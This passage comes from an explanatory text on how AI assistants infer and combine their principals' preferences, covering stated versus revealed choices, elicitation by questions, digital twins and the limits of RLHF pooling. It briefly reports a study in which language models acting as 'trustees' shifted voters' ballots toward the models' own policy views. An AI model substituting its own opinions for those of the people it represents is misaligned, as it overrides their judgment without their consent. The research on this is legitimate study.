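| What the agent knew about the person | Share of later choices it matched |
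|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two hard choices, or two Allais-type choices, were enough to do as well as the written instruction. The full record's three-point advantage is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question per person over 13 questions. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices matched 75%, so the language model was using most of the information in them.

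Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble expressing their preferences in text. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. People used words like "highest" and "chance" more often, while the AI more often wrote about expected value. But not every AI wrote better instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it matched only 71%.

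The agent with the choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the instruction did better for 28%, and they tied for 27%. Subjects also had to pick one agent to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Those who picked the agent with the instruction believed on average that it would do better, but it did worse.

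Chance probably accounts for part of both results. The two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so a single answer could often decide which agent counted as better for someone. Because the measure is this noisy, even people who knew which method suited them would sometimes seem to be guessing.

### Whether later choices are the right standard

The experiment scores both agents by what the person chose later. If she repeats her mistakes, this favours the agent that saw her earlier choices. Suppose Ana writes that the agent should always take the lottery with the higher average payment, and then twice takes a safe sum because she feels nervous. The agent that follows her instruction is marked wrong both times.

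The results are consistent with this worry. Among people who showed no Allais-type violations, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional violation lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instruction and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more violations have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But if the violations are mistakes, a person may leave them out of her instruction because she doesn't want the agent to repeat them. The success of the AI-written instructions doesn't show which explanation is right, because the AI wrote them from the choices.

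The objection is weaker for lotteries than for cigarettes. The subjects had real money at stake, had nobody to impress, and did not know that their later choices would be the benchmark. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that where people favour the present or want to look good, their true preferences may be unclear. A better test would show each person the cases where the two agents disagreed and ask her which decision she would keep.

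### When people's statements are the standard

An audit of Twitter used the opposite standard. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement such as replying or lingering. Users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

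Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. Yet users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

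The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by her answers and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed people deliberately asked for thus partly flattered their own group. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

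The study supports the claim that engagement can diverge from what people say they want, at least for political tweets. It can't show that the re-ranked feed serves them better, because the feed was sorted by the same answers used to judge it. The pool was also small, with about twenty tweets, and half of them came from the engagement algorithm.

### Delegates and trustees

An agent could also look beyond what a person says and does and judge for itself what would be good for them. Political theorists call a representative who does this a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who acts as constituents would. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in a 1774 speech to his electors in Bristol.

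Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested four language models in both roles. They used GPT-4o to generate profiles of 100 American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter in the short and the long term, and voted for the option with the higher weighted sum. They varied the weight given to the long term. They also asked each model for its own view of every policy without mentioning a voter.

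On policies where experts disagree, putting more weight on the long term moved the votes towards the model's own view. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its own view 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee. The change was largest for Republican profiles, for which agreement with the models' own views rose from 19% to nearly 62%. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

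On policies with an expert consensus, such as cutting carbon emissions, trustees generally voted with the experts more often. But every model's own view already matched the experts' on these policies, so the experiment can't show whether a model reasoned its way to the voter's long-term interest or substituted its own opinion. Since the voters were invented, nobody could say whether a trustee's vote served them. The smallest GPT model also gave unstable answers. On tariffs, its agreement with its own view fell from 64% as a delegate to 3% as a trustee.

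Ben has said that he wants to quit smoking, so an assistant that refuses to buy him cigarettes is following his own judgment and doesn't need to be a trustee in this sense. If he had said nothing, refusing would mean acting on the assistant's view of his interests.

### Ways to settle a conflict

An agent that receives both kinds of evidence without a rule for combining them will still have to resolve conflicts between them. When Ellis and Huang gave agents both the choices and the instruction, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of the cases where the two implied different predictions, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. They think the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, the developer's choice of language model partly determined whether the agent followed a person's words or her conduct.

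| Rule | Most reliable when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choices | The stakes are real and nothing tempts the person | She acts on impulse or a false belief, or never had the option she wanted |
| Follow the statements | The request is concrete and she has held it for a long time | She wants to look good, or can't describe what she likes |
| Treat both as noisy evidence of one objective | The agent knows how reliable each is | The errors are related, or the person is genuinely divided |
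| Ask her about the conflict | Conflicts are rare and the decision can wait | The answer depends on her mood, or she tires of the questions |

If the assistant treats both what people say and what they do as noisy evidence, its conclusion can depend on small assumptions. Suppose Ben says he prefers the city but has booked the mountains three times. The assistant starts with even odds on which he prefers. It thinks he would say "city" 80% of the time if he preferred the city and 30% of the time if he preferred the mountains. It also thinks he would book the mountains 70% of the time if he preferred them and 40% of the time if he didn't. If the three bookings were independent, there is a 67% chance that he prefers the mountains. If he repeated the first booking twice out of habit, the three count as only one piece of evidence, so the chance falls to 40% and the assistant should book the city.

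One way to get such reliabilities is to fix the meaning of a single action. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this with data from millions of Twitter users. They treated whether a user values a tweet as a hidden variable and assumed that users almost never value a tweet if they click "See less often" on it. From this they estimated how strongly other actions indicate value, and found that a retweet is better evidence than a reply, and a reply is better than a click. The method also assumes that "See less often" means the same thing whatever else the user did with the tweet. To estimate the remaining numbers, they compared randomly chosen recommendations with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that the two differed only in how many tweets users valued. They warn that this assumption fails if the algorithm was optimized for clicks, because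 people then click more for reasons other than valuing the tweets.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, assume a weaker link between what people say and what they do. They use statements to learn what kind of person someone is, even if the statements predict behaviour poorly. A job-seeker who says she has a 90% chance of accepting any job evidently cares less about pay than one who says 90% for well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest, even if both exaggerate. Comparing the actual choices of people who gave similar answers then helps to separate the effects of circumstances from those of character.

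In a survey of older Americans, people's statements implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their behaviour implied a smaller effect, and the method's combined estimate was close to the one from behaviour. The method assumes that people's answers capture the traits that influence both their circumstances and their choices, so an impulse that never shows in the answers would undermine it. It also predicts what people would do, but they might not want an agent to do it for them.

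All of these methods work poorly when a person's words and actions conflict. If Ben says he wants no cigarettes but buys twenty a day, an assistant that averages the two would order ten, which neither his words nor his actions support.

The assistant can avoid this by asking Ben which should count. Ben may be bad at predicting his own purchases and still be entitled to decide that his wish to quit should settle what the assistant buys. Ellis and Huang's result doesn't rule out asking him, because it concerns prediction. Their subjects could barely tell which agent would act more as they would. Ben's answer is another statement, and he might give a different one on a stressful morning, so the assistant should ask when he is calm and agree with him in advance on what would change the rule.

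### Reading Ana by her words and Ben by his conduct

An assistant that serves two people may have different kinds of evidence about each. Ana writes long messages about what she wants, while Ben rarely writes but leaves a long record of bookings. Relying on whichever kind is most informative about each person can distort the comparison between them.

Suppose hypothetical bias makes Ana overstate all her values by half, so the assistant infers values of 15 for the coast, 9 for the mountains and 0 for the city. It infers Ben's true values of 0, 5 and 6 from what he does. The coast now totals 15 and the mountains 14, so the assistant books the coast, Ana's favourite and Ben's least favourite. Any overstatement by Ana above 25% has this effect. The same bias can be harmless when it affects both people equally. If the assistant had relied on what both of them said and both had overstated by half,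 the mountains would still have won, by 16.5 to 15.

The distortion can also harm the person who speaks. If the assistant takes Ana's message that she'd be happy anywhere literally, it will choose the trip based on Ben's past bookings alone.

Judging one person by their words and another by their behavior can make an assistant see a disagreement where none exists. Suppose Ana and Ben both say they want a restful week, and both usually stay out late on holiday. An assistant that relies on what Ana says and what Ben does will conclude that she wants quiet and he wants late nights. It will then look for a compromise, even though the two have said and done the same things.

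The assistant should therefore use the same kind of evidence for each person where it can, even if this means ignoring some of what it knows about one of them. If it has only Ana's words and only Ben's bookings, it could ask Ben the questions that Ana has already answered, or offer Ana a few real choices. Ellis and Huang found that two well-chosen lottery choices were as useful as a written instruction, which suggests that this need not take long, although holidays have more features to weigh than lotteries.

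## Asking people what they want

If the assistant can't tell from Ben's messages and bookings whether he would enjoy the mountains, it can ask him. Asking people questions to learn their preferences is called elicitation. Each question takes some of Ben's time, so the assistant has to choose its questions well and know when to stop. One common approach has four steps.

1. The assistant assigns a probability to each utility function Ben might have.
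2. It chooses a question by working out what each possible answer would tell it.
3. When Ben answers, it updates these probabilities.
4. It repeats this until no further answer is worth the trouble of asking.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) treat asking a person what they want as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The person's preferences are the hidden state, the questions are the actions and the answers are the observations.

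### Gambles and comparisons

The standard gamble questions people using von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. To find Ana's value for the mountains, the assistant sets the coast at 10 and the city at 0, then asks whether she would prefer a guaranteed week in the mountains or a lottery with a 50% chance of the coast and a 50% chance of the city. Her true value is 6, so she takes the mountains, which shows that they are worth at least 5 to her. When the chance of the coast rises to 75%, she takes the lottery, so the mountains are worth at most 7.5. Each answer halves the range, and seven answers narrow it to less than 0.1.

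The gamble always compares a certain outcome with an uncertain one, which is a weakness because many people give certainty extra weight, as in Allais's choices. If Ana does, the assistant will set her value for the mountains too high. Choices between two lotteries reduce this problem, but they are harder to think about.

Pairwise comparisons avoid probabilities. Suppose Ana judges hotels only by quiet and price, with weights that add up to one. One hotel scores 8 for quiet and 2 for price, and another scores 4 and 7. If she picks the quieter hotel, her weight on quiet must be more than 5/9. Further comparisons narrow the range of possible weights.

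Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used this method to learn how people thought the American system for allocating donor hearts should balance six goals. These included years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. Participants compared the system's overall results, not individual patients, because the researchers wanted people to choose the goals and an algorithm to work out how to achieve them.

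An algorithm chose each comparison based on the person's earlier answers. The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 comparisons on average, with a range from 17 to 74. To test the learned weights, the researchers then gave each person ten random comparisons. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% after excluding those where the person said the options were too close to choose between. Many of the errors involved options with nearly equal scores under those weights. However, the researchers left out people who gave up, on average after 8.3 questions, so the results describe people patient enough to finish a long questionnaire.

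The method also assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six goals. Zilberstein and colleagues justify this partly by proving that, without a restriction like this, finding the best outcome for just two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

### Asking only enough to decide

An assistant often doesn't need a precise value. Suppose it knows only that Ben values the mountains at somewhere between 2 and 5, and it has no basis for assigning probabilities within that range. The couple's total is then between 8 and 11 for the mountains and 10 for the coast.

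The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his co-authors developed a method for such cases based on minimax regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) explains that a decision's maximum regret is the most it could fall short of the best available decision under any utility function that fits the answers so far. The agent chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

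If the assistant books the coast, it could lose at most 1, because the mountains might total 11. If it books the mountains, it could lose 2. So it would choose the coast for now. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes a procedure in which the agent computes this worst-case loss, asks a question, removes the utility functions that the answer rules out, and computes the loss again.

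One standard gamble is enough here. The assistant asks Ben whether he prefers a guaranteed week in the mountains or a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the city and a one-third chance of the coast. The city is worth 6 to him and the coast 0, so the lottery is worth 4. If he prefers the mountains, they are worth at least 4 to him, which brings their total value to at least 10, and the assistant can book them. If he prefers the lottery, the assistant can book the coast. Either way the maximum regret is zero, although the assistant still doesn't know exactly how much Ben values the mountains.

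The answer may not be enough for the next decision. If Ben has said he prefers the mountains and a lake with a total of 10.5 then becomes available, the assistant can't tell which has the higher total, because it knows only that the mountains total between 10 and 11. This is why Zilberstein and colleagues tried to learn each person's weights accurately, so that they could reuse them when the available policies changed.

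### What an answer is worth

When the assistant can assign probabilities, it can calculate the value of a question before asking it. Suppose Ben's value for the mountains is equally likely to be 5 or 2, and everything else in the original table is certain.

| Total for Ana and Ben | If Ben's value is 5 | If Ben's value is 2 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mountains | 11 | 8 | 9.5 |
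| City | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best choice once Ben has answered | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |

Without asking, the assistant should book the coast, for a total of 10. If it asks, it can book the mountains when they are worth 5 to Ben and the coast otherwise, for an expected total of 10.5. The question is therefore worth 0.5. In general:

value of a question = expected total of the best choice after the answer - expected total of the best choice now

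The assistant should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking, measured on the same scale.

Now suppose the assistant is also unsure whether Ana values the city at 0 or 2. The city's total would be 6 or 8, both below 10. Neither answer would change the booking, so asking has no value.

A rule that measures only information would not capture this difference. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) explains expected information gain, Dennis Lindley's 1956 measure of how much an answer can be expected to reduce uncertainty. Each of the two questions has two equally likely answers, so each provides one bit of information, but only Ben's answer can improve the holiday. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) accordingly proposes different criteria for choosing whom to question, depending on whether the aim is to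 predict a group's choice or an individual's.

A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. If Ben answers correctly 80% of the time, the question is worth only 0.2. If he is right no more than two thirds of the time, the question is worth nothing, because even the answer "5" would not make the mountains a better choice than the coast.

With two principals, asking both a question can also be valuable even when asking either one alone is not. Suppose Ana values the mountains at 6 or 4 and Ben values them at 5 or 3, all with equal chance and independently. The mountains then have an expected total of 9. One favourable answer raises it only to 10, which ties with the coast, so asking one person alone is worth nothing. Two favourable answers raise it to 11, which happens a quarter of the time, so asking both people is worth 0.25. An assistant that evaluates one question at a time would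 ask neither.

### Learning more about one person than the other

In the earlier example, the assistant asks only Ben a question. Over many decisions, an assistant that follows this rule could learn far more about one principal than the other.

Shah and Yu (2026) give an extreme case in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*. They study the Borda count, a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose 101 people vote on 50 options. Fifty of them rank option A first and B second, and another fifty rank B first and A second. The remaining person ranks A second to last and B last, so A wins by one point. To establish this, an agent can ask a hundred people for only their top two choices, but it has to ask the last person for nearly her whole ranking. That takes about 250 answers. Asking everyone to rank as many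 options as she does would take nearly 5,000.

Asking some people more questions than others does not by itself give anyone less influence. Ana's 10 for the coast counts in full even if the assistant never asks her anything, and questions that could not change the booking would only waste her time. Ben may have more reason to complain, since he has to spend time answering and give up more of his privacy.

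But the calculation depends on the assistant's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose Ben answers "2", so the assistant books the coast for a total of 10. If the city is actually worth 5 to Ana, booking the city would have given a total of 11. The assistant was certain that she valued it at 0 or 2, so it saw no reason to ask her and had no chance to discover the mistake. The assistant can also use what it learns about Ben to help him in later decisions, such as when he and Ana each want to travel alone.

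Some methods estimate only a group's overall preferences. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) chooses its questions for this purpose. This may be enough to pick a popular product, but an assistant for two people also needs information about who would lose from its choice.

Giving each person an equal chance to correct the assistant seems fairer than asking everyone the same number of questions. The assistant could begin by asking Ana and Ben if there is anything they would love or hate, and show them both the proposed booking before it pays. Ben could still get most of the detailed questions.

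### Questions from language models

The methods described so far need a list of options or features to ask about, but a language model can write its own questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues called this generative active task elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. The model used yes-or-no questions, open questions or concrete examples. Other participants instead wrote a description of what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments about new cases.

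The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method and topic. The model's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten settings, and people generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a description. Because the groups were small, many of the differences were not statistically significant. Descriptions could also be wrong. For example, one person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

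Later work showed that asking questions can also make answers worse. In *PrefDisco* (2025), a test of whether models can discover a user's preferences and adapt their answers, asking a fixed number of questions helped with social reasoning but hurt with maths and science. Bose and colleagues report that in 29% of attempts to elicit preferences on this test, frontier models gave answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer would have.

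One remedy is to calculate which question to ask instead of relying on the model's judgment. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a language model, without further training, to estimate the expected information gain of possible questions. Bose and colleagues first learn from many complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

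The new system asked each simulated user five questions, and its answers matched the user's preferences 80.8% of the time by the benchmark's measure. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions reached 68.5%. The trained model had 8 billion parameters, while the part of the new system that tracked preferences had about 12,000. When two users gave different answers to the same question, the new system changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model, which often behaved as if following a script. But the simulated users gave short answers to exactly what the system asked, and real people may be vaguer or change the subject.

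*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used answers that real people in the United States and Britain gave to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. Its system chose questions by how much it expected them to reveal about the other answers it had to predict, and stopped when it expected the remaining questions to add too little. It asked 8.1 of 131 questions on average and kept 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers provided. A standard adaptive test kept at most 42.2%. The full improvement was small, however, so the two methods differed by only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. On another survey, which covered Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, the system used a quarter of the available questions and kept only 62.5% of the improvement.

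Language models may add little when the important features are already known. In the heart transplant study, 13 participants also explained their choices in words. The simple weights predicted 82.3% of their check answers. The best language model, which was also given the explanations and the weights, predicted 79.2%. The difference is about four answers out of about 130, which is too small to show that the model was worse. But the result suggests that the explanations added little to what the choices had already shown.

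### Predicting answers from other people's

An agent with thousands of principals can't ask each of them about everything, but it can use some people's answers to predict other people's. In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) proposed STUMP, an early system of this kind. It combines a language model with a latent factor model, which describes each person by a few numbers estimated from her answers. For example, if people who like museums usually like cities, Ben's answer about museums helps predict his view of cities. Konya and colleagues report that the number of questions per person can stay constant as the numbers of people and topics grow.

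More recent work builds digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as a particular person would. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested them on 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. He trained language models on half of the participants to predict the choices of the other half from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models date from around 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

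The predictions were more useful for the group than for individuals. A random sample of 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions of some of the others' choices raised this to about 75%. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out in a total. But since the models predicted from personal characteristics, two people with the same characteristics would get the same predictions, however much they disagreed.

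More information about each person does not necessarily solve this problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and compared the people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies.

| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
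| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographic facts and answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 1 means the twin gave exactly the person's answer, while random answers scored 0.629. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, such as who trusted an algorithm more. The extra answers improved the correlation somewhat but barely improved the accuracy.

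Earlier studies had reported that digital twins reproduced people's answers 85% or 88% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the study with the higher figure did not compare its twins with twins given only demographic facts, so it couldn't show how much the personal answers added. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that, on personality questionnaires, a model can have a low average error simply by staying close to what most people answer.

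This is a risk for people who differ from the majority. The Brazilian models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and college-educated people better than those without a degree, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. The American twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

A confident prediction can also stop the assistant from asking. Suppose data about people like Ben suggest that only 10% of them value the mountains at 5 and the rest at 2. Ben's answer is then worth 0.1 instead of 0.5. If asking him reduces the value by 0.2, the assistant will book the coast without asking. That is reasonable on average, but if Ben is one of the 10%, he never gets the chance to correct the assistant.

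Xu and colleagues suggest using the population data to spot such people. If someone's answers don't fit the usual pattern, the agent could ask more questions before it relies on its predictions. The agent could also show people what it has inferred about them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports experiments that summarised people's preferences in words and let some participants confirm or remove items. An unusual person could correct a mistake this way if it appeared in the summary.

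### Wording and order

The preference a person states can depend on whether the assistant asks for a choice or a price, as preference reversals show. This conflicts with elicitation's assumption that questions reveal preferences without changing them.

When the assistant chooses questions based on earlier answers, Ana and Ben may also get them in different orders. If it asks Ana about crowded beaches and Ben about sea views just before asking each of them about the coast, part of the difference between their answers may come from the order. With a fixed questionnaire, both would at least answer the same questions in the same order.

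The evidence on how much this matters for language models' questions is limited. Li and colleagues compared the later judgments of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written descriptions, and saw no shift. This suggests that being questioned does not in general change people's judgments, but the study did not compare different wordings or orders of the same questions. Xu and colleagues did not test this either, because their system selected from existing survey answers and so could not affect what people said. Xu and colleagues also warn that people answer long surveys with less care as they go on, which makes later answers less reliable.

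The assistant can test an important answer by asking again in a different form. It might first ask Ben whether he would give up the mountains for a two-thirds chance of the city, and later whether he would give up that chance for the mountains. If both answers favour the mountains, it has better grounds for booking them. If his answers depend on the wording, asking again may not help, because he may not have a settled preference. The assistant could then show Ben and Ana both bookings and let them decide together. This assumes that Ben tries to answer honestly, and he may not once he realises how his answers affect the booking.

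## Telling the principals apart in shared data

Ana and Ben book from a joint account, so the assistant often can't tell which of them made a choice. Suppose it fits a single reward function to the whole record, as if one person had made every booking. Ana and Ben each made half of the bookings, every booking was a choice between two of the three destinations, and each pair came up equally often. The exponential choice model, with a *β* of 1, describes both people's choices. The fitted reward function then gives the highest reward to the destination chosen most often.

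| Ana's value for the mountains | Coast wins | Mountains win | City wins | Highest sum for the couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 57% | 43% | Mountains |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 46% | Coast |

The fitted reward function ranks the mountains first in both rows. That is correct in the first row but wrong in the second, where the coast totals 10 and the mountains total 7. Ana prefers the coast to the mountains twice as strongly in the second row, but she already chose the coast 98% of the time in the first, so the stronger preference barely changes the record.

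*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the learning system never receives. Examples include who answered, the day of the week, and the instructions that the people comparing the options were following. Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect comparisons from many people, usually fit one reward function to all the comparisons, and train the model to score highly on it.

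### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward function fitted in this way ranks options by Borda count, provided there is enough data and every pair is equally likely to be compared. Applied to pooled comparisons, this voting rule scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

Suppose a travel company trains an assistant on comparisons from 100 customers, 20 of whom use a wheelchair. The assistant can begin its description of a hotel with photos, prices or details of wheelchair access. In each comparison, a customer chooses between two of these openings and always picks the one they value more.

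| Description begins with | Value to 80 customers | Value to 20 wheelchair users | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Prices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Access details | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Access details have the highest average value, but the fitted reward function puts them last. They would still come last if they were worth 1,000 to each wheelchair user, because each comparison records only which option the person preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most students but badly hurts the few who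 need the grant.

The pooled ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if people's values differ from the average only by independent random amounts, drawn from the same distribution for every option. The hotel example violates this condition because people disagree mostly about one option.

The fitted reward function can also fail to put a majority's first choice on top. Suppose 60% of people rank the coast first, the mountains second and the city third, while 40% rank the mountains first, the city second and the coast third. The coast wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. The mountains win 40% of their comparisons with the coast and all of their comparisons with the city, an average of 70%, so the fitted reward function ranks them first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count.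 The coast could also have the highest average utility, for instance if the first group values the coast, mountains and city at 10, 1 and 0, and the second group values them at 0, 2 and 1.

The pooled ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes two equally common types of user. One type values three possible answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value, and it ranks first if the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives that people see. At 4%, the first answer overtakes the second, even with unlimited data.

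To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else liked each possible response. Changing the mix of options could change the pooled ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half of those 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough. These results come from estimated rewards, since nobody in the surveys compared options in pairs.

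A developer might still prefer Borda count to an average because it limits the influence of people with very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But choosing between the two methods is a decision about how to combine people's objectives, and a developer who pools the data has made that decision before learning what the objectives are.

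### What anonymous answers leave open

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn which option has the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. This holds even with only two options and two types of user, and for any choice model in which probabilities change smoothly with utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who always choose what they prefer.

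Two invented populations show why. Each person chooses once between the coast and the mountains, following the exponential model with a *β* of 1.

| Population | Chance of choosing the coast | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | 54% for everyone | Coast ahead by 0.16 |
| Divided, 70% of people | 75% | Coast ahead by 1.10 |
| Divided, the other 30% | 5% | Mountains ahead by 2.94 |

In the divided population, the mountains are ahead by 0.11 on average, so the best single choice differs between the two populations. But 54% of the answers are "coast" in both. Asking a million more people would estimate that share more precisely, but it wouldn't show which population they belong to.

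The difficulty arises because averaging people's choice probabilities gives a different result from averaging their utilities. As one option becomes better than another, the probability of choosing it rises quickly at first, then flattens out as it approaches 100%. A person who strongly prefers the mountains can't choose them more than 100% of the time, so her answer counts for little more than that of someone with a moderate preference.

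Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far this can lower average utility. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose *β* is 5, a fifth of people value one hotel at 1 and all the others at 0, and everyone else values that hotel at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first hotel has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for each of the others. Yet when people compare any two hotels, their answers split almost exactly in half, so if each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify the better hotel except by luck.

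With many options and one comparison per person, they prove that for every method there are cases where the best option has an average utility about this many times as high as the method achieves:

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(-*β*)) / (1 - e^(-*β*))

For a *β* of 5, the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 2.5, which doesn't fall as the number of people grows. For a *β* of 1, the figure is only 1.08, because the choice model is nearly a straight line over that range, so averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging utilities. The voting rule Maximal Lotteries always keeps the loss within the formula's figure, while Borda count can exceed it.

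### Why a second answer from the same person helps

Suppose the agent asks everyone in the two populations the same question again, and each person answers afresh. In the uniform population, someone who said "coast" the first time has a 54% chance of saying it again. In the divided population, the chance is 73%, because their first answer is evidence that they are in the group that likes the coast. The agent can now tell the populations apart by counting how many people said "coast" twice, which is 29% in the first and 39% in the second. It could not have done this by asking new people instead, because one person's answer doesn't show whether another person's preference is strong or weak.

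The agent has to record which answers came from the same person, but it doesn't need names. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much people differ, and they use this estimate to correct a standard training method. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained policy closer to the one that was best on average. The correction is approximate because two answers aren't enough to determine exactly how strong each person's preference is.

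Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers are enough. They consider people who compare the same two options repeatedly for the same task. If *p* is the probability that a person chooses the coast and *q* the probability that she chooses the mountains, her utilities satisfy:

*β* × (utility of coast - utility of mountains) = (*p* - *q*) + (*p*² - *q*²)/2 + (*p*³ - *q*³)/3 + ...

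Here *p*³ is the probability that the same person chooses the coast three times in a row. The agent can estimate it from three answers by one person, but not from one answer by each of three people, which gives only the cube of the population's average probability. With one answer per person, the agent can estimate only the first term, which is the information in the pooled data. Each further answer from the same person lets the agent estimate another term, and the part still missing shrinks exponentially.

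As a result, the number of answers needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. Halving the gap adds a roughly constant number of answers per person, though the agent also needs more people. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. A more obvious method is to estimate each person's utilities separately, keep the estimates within the permitted range and average them. They show that this method needs about four times as many answers per person each time the gap halves, because it can underestimate a very strong preference but never overestimate it, and averaging across people doesn't cancel this error.

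Logarithmic growth can still mean many questions. In the divided population, the sum of the terms still favours the coast after twelve answers from each person and favours the mountains only from the thirteenth on. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods uses a random number of answers from each person. On average it needs only a constant number, however small the gap, but some people must be available to answer many more.

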